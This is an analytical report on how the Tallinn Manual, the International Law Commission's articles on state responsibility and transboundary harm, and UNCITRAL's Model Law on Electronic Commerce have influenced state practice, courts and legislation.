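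Almost no other state has followed the United Kingdom in denying that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate. In July 2019 the Dutch government told its parliament that respect for sovereignty is an obligation in its own right, and that it generally endorsed Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual. France, Germany, Canada, Norway and Brazil, among others, have also treated sovereignty as something a cyber operation can violate, as have the common positions of the African Union and the European Union. The United States says that operating remotely on a computer in another country is not automatically unlawful, but could be in certain circumstances, even without force or intervention. Israel has left open whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

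States broadly agree with Rule 4 but disagree about how much interference violates it. Germany excludes negligible effects, and Canada takes a similar position. France says that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach its sovereignty. The African Union says that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state's territory is unlawful, and it expressly rejects a minimum level of harm. Russia's theft of the British television station's emails was illegal by the African Union's standard but probably not under the manual's commentary.

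The Tallinn experts noticed the question on which governments differ but disagreed about it themselves, so more skilful drafting could not have settled it. Their unanimous rule has wide support partly because it leaves that question open.

### What counts as an attack

"Attack" has a technical meaning in the law of armed conflict. Many rules that protect civilians, including the bans on attacking civilian objects and on causing excessive civilian harm, apply only to attacks. If a cyber operation does not count as an attack, an army may be free to direct it at civilians, subject only to some more general duties of care.

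Rule 92 of the manual defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to cause injury or death to people, or damage or destruction to objects. The experts disagreed about whether a computer counts as damaged if it stops working but suffers no physical harm. Most of them said it does if restoring the system requires replacing physical components. Some would also have included cases that require reinstalling the operating system.

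Suppose an army shuts down the enemy's card payment system for a week and then lets it restart. Shops close and people cannot buy food, but no hardware needs replacing. Under the majority view this is probably not an attack, unless the army could expect injuries or deaths to follow. In a 2019 defence ministry paper, France explicitly disagreed with the Tallinn experts' reliance on physical effects. France considers an operation an attack if the target no longer provides its service, even if the loss is temporary and reversible.

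Data raise a similar problem. Most of the Tallinn experts held that data are not an "object" in the legal sense, because nobody can see or touch them. On that view, an army could erase a country's land registry without attacking a civilian object, though it could not lawfully burn the same records on paper. A minority would have protected data essential to the civilian population. The ICRC has long warned that the majority view leaves a serious gap in protection.

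Several states now side with the minority or go beyond it. France protects civilian content such as bank and medical records. Norway and Romania hold that an army may attack data only if the data are a military objective. So does Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 because of a ransomware gang's attacks. Israel disagrees and limits the word "object" to tangible things. It also counts an operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage or injury, so loss of function alone is not enough.

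| Text | When does a cyber operation breach sovereignty? | When is it an attack in wartime? |
|---|---|---|
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, 2017 | If it causes a loss of function or interferes with government functions; the experts disagreed on the exact threshold | If it is likely to cause injury, death or damage; most experts included a loss of function that requires new parts |
| Britain, 2018 and 2021 | Never on that ground alone | If its effects are like those of a conventional attack |
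| France, 2019 | Any unauthorised penetration may be enough | If the target stops providing its service, even for a time |
| Israel, 2020 | Left open | Only if it is likely to cause injury or physical damage |
| Germany, 2021 | If its effects are more than negligible | If it causes harmful effects on systems, on data, or on people and objects |

The manual's definition of a cyber attack has won less support than its rule on sovereignty. Rule 4, on sovereignty, states a general proposition that most governments accept. Rule 92 required a specific definition, and some governments have since favored broader ones and others narrower ones. Many states have still not taken a position, and no definition has majority support. Most of the statements so far come from countries that were not at war when they made them.

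### Agreement and reliance

A government can agree with a Tallinn rule without having relied on the manual, and sovereignty is the clearest example. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in the Corfu Channel without permission. Any competent foreign ministry could have started from that judgment and reached something like the manual's Rule 4. The African Union's position similarly starts from a state's authority over its territory.

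The way governments frame the question is better evidence of influence. The Dutch letter endorses Rule 4 by number, and Germany's position refers to the manual repeatedly. Canada and Norway ask whether an operation interfered with "inherently governmental functions", the Tallinn experts' term for their second type of violation. France's paper disagrees with the manual but is also evidence of its influence, because the French lawyers plainly had the manual's definition of an attack in front of them when they wrote their own. Schmitt has also reviewed individual positions in public. His article in the collection Just Security's *Tallinn Manual* analyzes what Germany said about the use of force and the law of war.

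Mačák makes the strongest case for the manual's importance. He sees expert projects as "norm-making laboratories" in which states can examine a proposed rule and react to it. Those reactions then contribute to custom and treaty interpretation. On this view, Britain's rejection of the sovereignty rule was a kind of success, because it was a clear official statement on a question the government had previously avoided and it led others to reply.

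He also collected officials' praise for the manuals. A Croatian prime minister called the first edition "the first step in codifying cyber law", an Estonian president described the manuals as an aid in forming national positions, and a Dutch foreign minister spoke of a "roadmap". All three spoke at occasions connected with the manual or its sponsor, so their praise is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a more sceptical official, Brian Egan, the U.S. State Department's legal adviser. In November 2016 he urged governments to publish their views, warning that interpretations from non-governmental groups might not reflect the views of many or most states. He wanted to prevent the mechanism that Mačák describes, in which the experts have the final say.

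The manual was not the only pressure on governments. The major attacks of 2016 and 2017 would have raised the same legal questions without it, and from 2019 the UN was asking states for their views. Britain's speech came fifteen months after the second edition, and the Dutch letter came fourteen months after the speech. This timing is consistent with a chain of replies but does not prove one. Governments would probably have taken positions without the manual, but it probably led them to do so earlier and in more detail.

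### Words and conduct

A more basic objection to the national position papers is that they are only words. They still count as state practice because they are official statements, but the International Law Commission also says that practice that varies may deserve less weight. A government's secret conduct cannot help form a custom until other states learn of it, and most cyber operations are secret. The published record therefore consists largely of what governments are willing to say, and it could give a misleading picture of what they do.

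When states' cyber operations become public, they do not always match the states' stated legal positions. In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to make the program delete itself from about 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. This helped the computers' owners, but France had changed machines in other countries, apparently without asking each government. That same year, France said that any such effects on its own territory could breach its sovereignty. No government is known to have protested the Retadup operation, perhaps because none minded, or perhaps because states do not believe in as strict a rule as some of them have announced.

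The United States has acted more openly. In late 2018, as Mačák recounts from press reports, U.S. Cyber Command targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the midterm elections. It is hard to tell whether that operation would have broken Rule 4, because little is known about what it did to their computers. A government that has called unauthorised access unlawful in writing will find it awkward to defend its own intrusions, since others can quote its position against it, but so far no state has had to do so before a court.

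### The UN talks and the courts

States have negotiated separately at the UN throughout this period. In 2013 and 2015, a group of government experts agreed that international law applies to cyberspace. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, when members could not settle how self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war apply. Rival Western and Russian proposals then led to two parallel processes, which both reached consensus in 2021. Fifteen governments published national positions alongside one of the 2021 reports. A second round of talks open to all UN members ended in July 2025 with a decision to set up a permanent forum.

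None of the consensus reports uses the Tallinn Manual as authority. They repeat general principles, such as sovereignty and the peaceful settlement of disputes, and add voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. They do not settle the threshold for a breach of sovereignty or define an attack. A NATO-accredited centre sponsored the manual, so states such as Russia would not accept it in the talks. Governments have instead introduced its ideas through their own statements, which lets them leave out whatever they dislike.

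No international court has yet decided a dispute between states over a cyber operation, so none has had to decide whether the manual or its critics are right. Sanctions have not tested the manual either. The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, on six people and three organisations linked to attacks including NotPetya. It acted under its own regulation and did not need to show that a state had broken a Tallinn rule.

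The manual was at step 1 on the scale of uptake from 2013. It reached step 2 by July 2019 at the latest, six years after the first edition and two after the second, when the Dutch government used Rule 4 as authority for its own view of the law. San Remo took about as long to reach step 2, but it had received a stronger endorsement in 1997, three years after publication, when the United States told the International Court of Justice that most of San Remo's provisions reflected customary law. The United States has not said anything similar about Tallinn.

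Many of the 154 rules are binding, but they apply treaties and customs that already existed, so their binding force does not come from the manual. The general rule on sovereignty is arguably at step 3 for most states, though it too rests on older law and Britain still denies it. The experts' own additions, especially the thresholds for a breach and the definition of a cyber attack, remain at step 2, where some governments cite them in agreement and others cite them to reject them.

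## International Law Commission articles on state responsibility and transboundary harm

The Tallinn experts took their rules on when a state is responsible for its hackers, and when it may retaliate against another state's, largely from 59 articles on state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 jurists, finished these articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, so no state has ratified them, but international courts treat many of them as binding. In the same year the Commission finished 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, which deal much more directly with risky technology but have had much less effect.

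### How the Commission writes a draft

Governments nominate candidates for the Commission, and the UN General Assembly elects the members for five-year terms. Each region has a set share of the seats, and no two members may come from the same country. The Commission's statute requires only "recognized competence in international law". Some members are professors, but many have been ambassadors or legal advisers to foreign ministries, so they usually know what governments will accept.

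A project starts with a short outline. In 2024, for example, the Commission put compensation for wrongful acts on its long-term programme, and a year later moved it to its active programme, according to the International Law Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2025). One member, the special rapporteur, then writes a series of reports that propose articles and collect the evidence for them. The whole Commission debates each report and sends the articles to a drafting committee, which settles the wording. A commentary explains each article and cites the supporting practice and judgments.

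The first reading ends when the Commission adopts a full set of articles and commentaries. Governments then usually have a year or more to comment in writing, in addition to the yearly debate in the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee. The rapporteur revises the text in light of the comments. The Commission then goes through it a second time and sends the final version to the Assembly with advice on what to do next.

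Government comments can change a Commission text. In *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session*, Jalloh, the member from Sierra Leone, credits his government's comments with adding slavery and the slave trade to the list of crimes for which officials lose their immunity from foreign prosecution. The procedure is also slow. The immunity project joined the Commission's programme in 2007 and completed its first reading in 2022. In 2025 the drafting committee agreed on all twelve conclusions on general principles of law, a separate project, but the Commission postponed adopting them because there was no time to submit and translate the commentaries.

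### Forty-five years on state responsibility

A League of Nations conference failed in 1930 to agree on the responsibility of states for injuries to foreigners. The Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, the Cuban lawyer F. V. García-Amador, wrote six reports on it between 1956 and 1961. By then agreement was even harder, because Western governments wanted a minimum standard of protection for their citizens and companies abroad, while many Latin American and newly independent states saw that standard as an excuse for foreign interference. The Commission never adopted any of his draft articles.

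Roberto Ago, an Italian professor who became rapporteur in 1963, avoided the dispute by leaving out what states owe to foreigners or anyone else. He dealt only with what follows when a state breaks any obligation. Lawyers call the obligations primary rules and the consequences of breaking them secondary rules. A Soviet and an American lawyer who disagreed about nationalising oil companies could still agree that a state is responsible for the acts of its police.

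The Commission had provisionally adopted Ago's part of the text by 1980, but completing the first reading took two more rapporteurs and sixteen more years. The 1996 version included an article on international crimes committed by states themselves, such as aggression, and compulsory arbitration for disputes over countermeasures. Many governments objected to one or both. James Crawford, an Australian professor, took over in 1997 and finished the project in four years. His last report, *Cuarto informe sobre la responsabilidad de los Estados* (Crawford, 2001), still listed dispute settlement first among the general questions left to decide. The final text omits compulsory arbitration and replaces the article on state crimes with two short articles on serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that states cannot set aside by agreement.

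Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. The next articles set out whose conduct counts as the state's own. Article 4 covers state organs such as ministries, courts and the police, and Article 5 covers others whom the law authorises to exercise government powers. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The rest of the text deals with excuses, reparation, who may bring a claim, and countermeasures.

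The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025), the Secretary-General's latest compilation of decisions that refer to the articles, includes a good example of attribution. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Cossacks attacked musicians who were performing in the street. In *Verzilov v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights cited Article 5 and found weighty reasons to hold Russia responsible. Russia had invited the Cossacks to help the police keep order and closely supervised their work, so it mattered little whether they were formally on duty during the attack.

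The members of the Commission disagreed in 2001 about whether to ask for a treaty. Supporters wanted certainty and a binding way to settle disputes. Opponents feared that a diplomatic conference would reopen compromises that had taken decades, and that a treaty with few parties would cast doubt on rules that courts already treated as custom. The Commission compromised by advising the General Assembly to take note of the articles first and consider a conference later. In December 2001 the Assembly took note of the articles, attached the text to its resolution and commended it to governments. It did so again in 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013 and 2016, according to a later United Nations resolution.

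### Necessity in the courts

The route from draft to custom is easiest to follow in Article 25, on necessity. A state that pleads necessity argues that it had to break an obligation. The plea succeeds only if breaking the obligation was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community. The plea fails if the state helped to cause the emergency or if the obligation itself excludes it.

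When the Commission drafted the rule on necessity in 1980, many lawyers doubted that it existed. It also had a bad history, since Germany's chancellor had used necessity to justify invading Belgium in 1914. Better evidence came from 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil and no government protested, but the lack of protest over one incident fell far short of showing a general practice.

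In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that the conditions for pleading necessity in the Commission's 1980 draft article reflected customary international law. Hungary had agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, but in 1989 it stopped work and pleaded ecological necessity, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. Hungary and its opponent, Slovakia, both accepted the draft article as the test. The Court held that Hungary did not meet the conditions, because the dangers were uncertain or distant and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

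The Court reached this conclusion without surveying state practice, relying mainly on the Commission's work and the agreement of the parties. In 2001 the Commission's final commentary on necessity cited the judgment in support of the article, so each body had relied on the other. Their agreement is some evidence of custom, because governments had had seventeen years to object to the draft, but it falls well short of the general practice, accepted as law, that the Commission later required in its conclusions on identifying custom.

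Later courts did not reopen the question. In 1999 the UN's law of the sea tribunal heard a claim over the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had seized for selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast. Guinea argued that it needed to protect its customs revenue. The tribunal took the conditions for necessity from the Danube judgment, held that Guinea did not meet them, and ordered it to pay about $2.1 million. In 2004 the International Court of Justice referred to Article 25 when it advised that Israel's wall in the West Bank was unlawful. The court was not convinced that the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests.

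The hardest cases came from Argentina's economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, when the government converted gas tariffs from dollars to pesos and froze them. Foreign investors claimed compensation under investment treaties, and Argentina pleaded necessity. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators applied Article 25 as customary international law. They found that the crisis was severe, but that Argentina had other options and had contributed to the crisis. They awarded CMS, an American company, about $133 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), a different panel excused Argentina for about seventeen months of the same crisis. It relied mainly on a clause in the investment treaty but found support in Article 25. In 2010 a review committee annulled the award in Enron's case against Argentina because the arbitrators had relied on an economist's opinion instead of deciding what "only way" in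 Article 25 meant in law.

Nobody in these cases seriously disputed that the article was law, but they disagreed about what it required. Because it was written for states in general, it gave arbitrators little help with a currency crisis. Argentina refused to pay the CMS award until a settlement in 2013.

The rule on necessity therefore reached step 3 on the scale of uptake in 1997, seventeen years after the Commission drafted it and four years before the articles were complete. It reached step 4 in 1999 with the order against Guinea.

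### What the citations show

The Secretary-General's compilation lists 420 publicly available decisions from January 2001 to January 2025 that refer to the articles, 970 times in all. An earlier United Nations report listed 163 cases and 392 references up to January 2016, so courts and tribunals referred to the articles more often in the nine years after that date than in the fifteen before it, though they refer to some articles more than others.

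| Articles | Subject | References, 2001–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Full reparation for the injury | 112 |
| 4 | Conduct of state organs | 109 |
| 36 | Compensation | 61 |
| 5 | Others exercising government powers | 60 |
| 25 | Necessity | 26 |
| 49 to 54 | Countermeasures | 15 |
| 40 and 41 | Serious breaches of peremptory norms | 8 |
| 48 | Claims by states other than the injured one | 3 |

No decision in the count refers to Articles 18, 19, 46, 54 or 59. Article 18 covers coercing another state into a wrongful act, and Article 54 covers measures by states that are not themselves injured. The count is imperfect, because one of its tables has no entry for Article 42, on when an injured state may bring a claim, although the same United Nations compilation quotes a 2024 ruling in which the International Court of Justice treated that article as customary law.

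Of the 970 references, 669 come from arbitral tribunals, mostly ones hearing claims by foreign investors against governments. Another 103 come from the European Court of Human Rights and only 35 from the International Court of Justice. The large share from investor cases explains much of the table, because investors have to prove that a ministry or state company acted for the state and that they are owed money, but have no use for the rules on countermeasures.

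The dominance of investment cases also weakens the evidence for custom, because the Commission wrote the articles on reparation to cover claims between states. The arbitrators in *Rockhopper v. Italy* (2022) noted that the rule of full reparation is customary only between states, and accepted it for investors as a general principle of law. Most tribunals do not discuss the difference. David Caron, an American arbitrator and scholar, warned in 2002 that arbitrators might defer to the articles too readily and treat them almost as legislation.

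Courts and tribunals that cite the Commission's articles do not always apply them, and some misstate them. In *Mason v. South Korea* (2024), the arbitrators refused to apply Article 8 because the trade agreement had its own, narrower rules on attribution. In 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights listed damage as one of three conditions of state responsibility and attributed all three to the Commission's articles, widely recognised as custom. But Article 2 sets only two conditions, attribution and breach, and the Commission deliberately left damage out.

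Even with these caveats, there is strong evidence that the core articles have become customary law. In 2023, in a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice said that the duty to stop a continuing wrongful act (Article 30) is custom. In 2024, in a case between Azerbaijan and Armenia, it said the same of the rule that a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound it at the time of the act (Article 13). Governments also rely on the articles in cases against each other, and their pleadings are official statements of what they take the law to be.

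The articles on attribution, breach and reparation are at steps 3 and 4. Those on countermeasures by uninjured states and on serious breaches are probably no higher than step 2, and governments disagreed most about them in 2001.

### The 2025 debate on a treaty

The Sixth Committee discussed the articles again on four days in October and November 2025. A working group open to all UN members, led by Pedro Sloboda of Brazil, met three times in between. In 2022, the General Assembly had asked for the group "with a view to taking a decision" on a treaty or some other step.

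The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* reports that supporters of a treaty argued that negotiation would give every state an equal say and make the law more certain. It could also add procedures for settling disputes, to prevent states from abusing the rules. Some warned that continued inaction would make governments look uninterested and damage the Commission's standing, while courts developed the law in different directions. Portugal and many African and Latin American states have long favoured a treaty.

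The Nordic countries, Britain and the United States have long opposed turning the articles into a treaty. Opponents in 2025 argued that negotiations would upset the balance of the text and bring hidden disagreements into the open. They also called a treaty unnecessary, since courts and governments already use the articles and most of the articles reflect customary law. Some delegations mentioned a middle course in which the General Assembly would adopt the articles as a declaration, reaffirming their authority without renegotiating them.

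Opponents of a convention are probably right about the core rules, which already bind nearly every state as custom. If forty states ratified a convention on responsibility, the other hundred and fifty could argue that they had chosen not to accept its rules. Supporters have a better case on countermeasures and on claims by uninjured states, because courts rarely rule on these and waiting for more judgments may settle little. Governments that want an equal say in developing the law also have a point, since most citations of the articles come from private arbitrators, whom the parties appoint case by case.

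The Committee took no decision on a treaty. On 21 November it agreed without a vote to commend the articles once more and to ask for more comments and another compilation. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 15 December, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. A working group will take up the subject in 2028, in four meetings over consecutive days, again "with a view to taking a decision". In the meantime, the Assembly encourages governments to hold an informal commemoration of the articles' twenty-fifth anniversary.

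### Preventing harm from hazardous activities

Building a chemical plant near a border does not break international law, but a leak may still harm people on the other side. In 1978 the Commission started a separate project on harm from lawful activities. For almost twenty years it made little progress on who should pay for such harm. Governments were not eager to settle the question either, and none brought a claim against the Soviet Union after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. In 1997 the Commission split the project and dealt with prevention first. It finished the articles on prevention in 2001 and added non-binding principles on compensation in 2006.

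The 2001 articles on transboundary harm cover activities that risk significant harm in another country "through their physical consequences". This includes harm from a leak, an explosion or a flood, but not from a banking crisis that spreads abroad. Risk combines probability and severity, so the articles cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. According to the commentary, "significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious.

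Suppose a company wants to build a pesticide factory on a river just upstream from a border.

- **Prevention.** The country where the factory will stand must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so the government has to make a proper effort but does not guarantee success. The more dangerous the activity, the more care it must take.
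- **Authorisation.** The company may not build or run the factory without a permit. The same applies to factories that already exist and to major changes in how they operate. If the company breaks the conditions, the government must take suitable action, which may include withdrawing the permit.
- **Risk assessment.** Before it decides on the permit, the government must have an assessment of the possible harm across the border, including harm to the environment.
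- **Notification.** If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the neighbouring country and send it the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding.

If either government asks, the two then consult and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. If they cannot agree, the first government may still issue the permit, but it must take the neighbour's interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. For a dangerous technology that only a few companies or armies understand, that exception could cover most of what the neighbour needs to know.

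The articles on prevention of transboundary harm are primary rules, unlike the articles on state responsibility. They require governments to set up permit systems, pay for assessments and delay profitable projects. The Commission asked the General Assembly to turn them into a treaty, a step it had not advised taking immediately for the articles on state responsibility, but the Assembly treated the two texts much alike. It commended the articles on prevention to governments in 2007 and has returned to them every few years since without opening treaty negotiations.

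### What the courts made of the duty to prevent

Courts have accepted the main duties in these articles, though usually without relying on the Commission. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. It left the content of the assessment to each country's own law. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea quoted the Commission's commentary on the duty of prevention to explain what due diligence means. It added that the standard of care is stricter for riskier activities.

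The International Court of Justice enforced the duty to assess in December 2015. Costa Rica had built a road along its border river with Nicaragua without studying the possible effects on the river. It argued that it faced an emergency because Nicaraguan troops had occupied disputed territory nearby. The Court rejected this argument and held that Costa Rica had broken international law, although Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm. Under the judgment, a state must first find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the other state and consult it where necessary. These steps closely resemble the Commission's articles, but the Court based them mainly on its own earlier judgment in *Pulp Mills*.

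Climate cases have since brought together the duty to prevent harm and the rules on state responsibility. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that each state answers for its own share of responsibility and cannot excuse itself because others also emit greenhouse gases. It cited Article 47 on state responsibility, which covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate under a stringent standard of due diligence, which includes risk assessment, notification and consultation. It also held that the customary rules on state responsibility apply to breaches, rejecting the argument that the climate treaties had replaced them.

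An advisory opinion is not directly binding, but the General Assembly has since taken up this part of it in a resolution. According to the Moscow research centre ICLRC, the resolution states that a state that breaks its climate obligations is internationally responsible and remains bound by them. The Commission also returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, when it worked on a new project on due diligence in international law, as Fedorov and colleagues report.

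The articles on prevention reached step 2 in 2011, ten years after the Commission adopted them, when the seabed chamber cited their commentary as authority. The duties to prevent harm and to notify the neighbouring state are at step 3, and the duty to assess the risk reached step 4 in 2015. The Commission was only partly responsible for this progress, since arbitrators had already held Canada liable in 1941 for smelter fumes that crossed into the United States, and a 1991 European treaty required assessments and notification. The Commission's more detailed additions, such as the general permit requirement and the six-month wait, have no comparable support from the courts and are still at step 1.

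### How many Commission drafts became treaties

Delegations in the 2025 debate had a note from the UN Secretariat on how the Assembly had dealt with earlier Commission texts. Seventeen treaties, not counting optional protocols, grew out of Commission drafts, and thirteen of them have entered into force.

| Outcome | Number | Subjects, with the year of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force, more than 100 parties | 5 | Diplomats (1961), consuls (1963), the law of treaties (1969), crimes against diplomats (1973), the International Criminal Court (1998) |
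| Treaty in force, fewer than 100 parties | 8 | The law of the sea (four treaties, 1958), statelessness (1961), special missions (1969), treaties of successor states (1978), international rivers (1997) |
| Treaty still short of the ratifications it needed in 2025 | 4 | Missions to international organisations (1975), property and debts of successor states (1983), treaties with international organisations (1986), immunity of states from lawsuits (2004) |
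| Draft articles finished between 1999 and 2019, no treaty yet | 10 | State responsibility and transboundary harm (both 2001), and eight others |

The number of parties to a treaty is not always a good measure of its influence. A 1982 treaty that governments negotiated themselves largely replaced the four earlier treaties on the law of the sea. Courts have also applied some rules from treaties with few parties as customary law, including parts of the treaty on states' immunity from lawsuits. The Commission has also produced conclusions, guidelines and principles, such as its conclusions on custom, that it did not intend to become treaties.

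All seventeen treaties came from drafts that the Commission had finished by 1994. Governments have agreed to negotiate treaties on only two of the ten sets of draft articles it has finished since then. In December 2024 the Assembly decided to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate a treaty on crimes against humanity, using articles that the Commission completed in 2019. It also decided to conclude an agreement on protecting people in disasters by the end of 2027, eleven years after the Commission finished that draft.

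The planned treaty on crimes against humanity would require its parties to make these crimes punishable under their own laws and to prosecute suspects or hand them over. A court cannot easily oblige a state to pass a criminal statute by citing a draft, so the drafters needed a treaty more than Crawford did. If the conference keeps to its timetable, states will agree on the treaty ten years after the Commission finished its text, and they will still have to ratify it.

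## The UN model law on electronic commerce and its successors

A model law becomes binding once a national legislature enacts it, unlike the International Law Commission's drafts. In June 1996 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which has become its most widely enacted text on digital trade.

### Laws written for paper

By the early 1990s a company could send an order to a supplier's computer in seconds, but the order's legal value was often doubtful. Statutes in many countries, drafted with paper in mind, required certain contracts and trade documents to be "written", "signed" or "original". A buyer who regretted a purchase could argue that an electronic message was none of these.

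Some companies signed paper agreements to treat each other's electronic messages as binding. According to the history UNCITRAL (1999) published with the model law, this was not enough, because two companies cannot agree to set aside a mandatory statute and their agreement does not bind outsiders, such as a bank or an insurer.

In 1985 UNCITRAL recommended that governments review their requirements for writing and handwritten signatures. The General Assembly endorsed the recommendation, but little changed. According to the *Guide to Enactment of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce*, a Norwegian committee on trade procedures suggested that this was because UNCITRAL had advised governments to update their laws without indicating how. In 1992 UNCITRAL told a working group to write the rules.

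### How UNCITRAL drafts

The General Assembly elects UNCITRAL's member states, which numbered 36 in 1996 and number 70 today. Working groups do most of the drafting, and Estrella Faria (2023) describes how governments send them delegates chosen for their expertise in the subject. Other states and invited organisations, including business associations, may speak as freely as members. A secretariat of lawyers in Vienna prepares the papers. The delegates work by consensus and very rarely vote.

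Block-Lieb (2020), in *A Sociology of International Commercial Law*, describes this kind of lawmaking as technical and often invisible. She draws on hundreds of interviews and about twelve years of observing UNCITRAL with the sociologist Terence Halliday, partly as delegates themselves. Their case studies cover shipping, insolvency and secured lending, so they are only indirect evidence about the group on electronic commerce.

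That group worked from articles drafted by the secretariat and from a British proposal. The delegates first planned to call the result "model statutory provisions", because a country might scatter the rules among its existing laws. They later decided that the text was coherent enough to enact as one statute. All governments could comment before UNCITRAL adopted the text, four years after ordering the work. Britain and the International Chamber of Commerce had wanted a rule on contract terms that are mentioned but not reproduced in a message, and UNCITRAL added one in 1998.

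### Three principles

The first of the model law's three basic principles is non-discrimination. Under Article 5, nobody may deny information legal effect "solely on the grounds that it is in the form of a data message", a term that covers everything from telex to email. The word "solely" means that information can still be denied legal effect on other grounds, so a contract that would be void for fraud on paper is also void if it is made by email.

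The second is technology neutrality, meaning that the law does not require or favour a particular technology. The drafters feared that a rule written around the methods of 1996 would soon be out of date.

The third, functional equivalence, is the most important. The drafters identified the purpose of each paper requirement and set conditions under which an electronic message could serve it. They listed eleven reasons why laws require writing, such as providing evidence, making people aware that they are committing themselves, and helping tax inspectors. But a message that had to serve all eleven purposes would face a stricter test than paper does. For example, some legal systems accept a note in pencil as writing, although anyone can rub it out. The drafters therefore required only that people be able to read the information again later.

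### A coffee contract by email

Suppose a coffee roaster emails an exporter abroad, offering to buy forty tonnes of beans at a fixed price, and types his name at the end. The exporter accepts by email. The price of coffee then falls and the roaster refuses to pay. His country has enacted the model law, but an older statute there makes large sales enforceable only if they are in writing and signed by the buyer. Another old statute requires importers to present an original weight certificate. Article 11 of the model law allows offers and acceptances by email, so the dispute depends on the requirements in the older statutes.

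Under Article 6, an electronic message counts as **writing** if its information is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". Both emails meet this test because they are still in the parties' mailboxes. A message that an app deleted after one reading might not. The roaster can't show that the emails fail the test by pointing out that somebody could edit a saved email, because that affects only how much a judge should trust it as evidence.

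For a **signature**, Article 7 requires a method that identifies the roaster and shows that he approved the content. The method must also be as reliable as is appropriate in the circumstances, including the value of the deal, the parties' earlier dealings and the customs of the trade. A typed name is probably enough if the two have traded by email for years, but a judge might expect something more secure from a new customer ordering millions of dollars' worth of coffee from a free email account. Because the test is so flexible, the exporter cannot be sure that the signature is good enough until a judge has ruled.

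An **original** is harder to define, because everyone who receives an electronic document receives a copy. Article 8 therefore requires a reliable assurance that the information has stayed complete and unaltered since it was first in final form, and that someone can display it when needed. A certificate file would qualify if the weighing company had sealed it with a digital signature that reveals any later change, but an unprotected file might not. If the company wrote the certificate on paper and scanned it, the assurance must cover the time since the paper version was completed.

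The roaster might also claim somebody else sent the email. Under Article 13, the exporter can treat it as his if the sender was, for example, an employee with access to his account, unless the exporter knew or should have known he had not authorised it. If a stranger broke into the account, she can rely on the message only if she properly applied a security check he had agreed to beforehand.

Several of these articles end with a blank space where a legislature can list exceptions. The drafters included the space to make the text more acceptable, but they warned in the guide that many exceptions would defeat the text's purpose.

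South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal decided a similar dispute in *Spring Forest Trading v Wilberry* (2014). Two companies had agreed that they could cancel their contracts only in a signed document, and then cancelled them by email. One of them later denied that the names typed under the emails were signatures. The court held that the typed names were signatures under a section of South Africa's 2002 act that closely follows the wording of Article 7.

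The same act also shows how far a country can depart from the model. If a South African statute, rather than just a contract, requires a signature without specifying the type, only an "advanced" electronic signature from an accredited provider is valid, so the roaster's typed name would not be enough.

### What the enactment count includes

In October 2026 UNCITRAL's status page listed legislation "based on or influenced by" the model law in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. The count of jurisdictions makes the model law's reach look much wider than it is, because 86 of them are parts of federations, dependent territories or other areas with their own commercial laws. These are 53 American states and territories, 13 Canadian provinces and territories, 9 British dependencies and overseas territories, 8 Australian states and territories, Hong Kong, Macao and a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi.

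Canada, the United States and Britain are among the 88 states only because of laws in their provinces, states or territories. For Britain, the page lists laws in places such as Jersey and Bermuda but no law for Britain itself. The other 85 entries are national laws.

UNCITRAL qualifies the list further in its notes. All 66 American and Canadian entries are uniform acts that it describes as "influenced by" the model law, and it describes six other laws in similar terms. For 22 countries, including India and South Africa, it excludes the provisions on certification and electronic signatures from the listing. UNCITRAL also warns that legislatures have "the flexibility to depart from the text" and that its list is "only indicative".

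Several large economies are missing, including Japan, Brazil, Indonesia and Russia. The only EU members that appear are France, Ireland, Malta and Slovenia.

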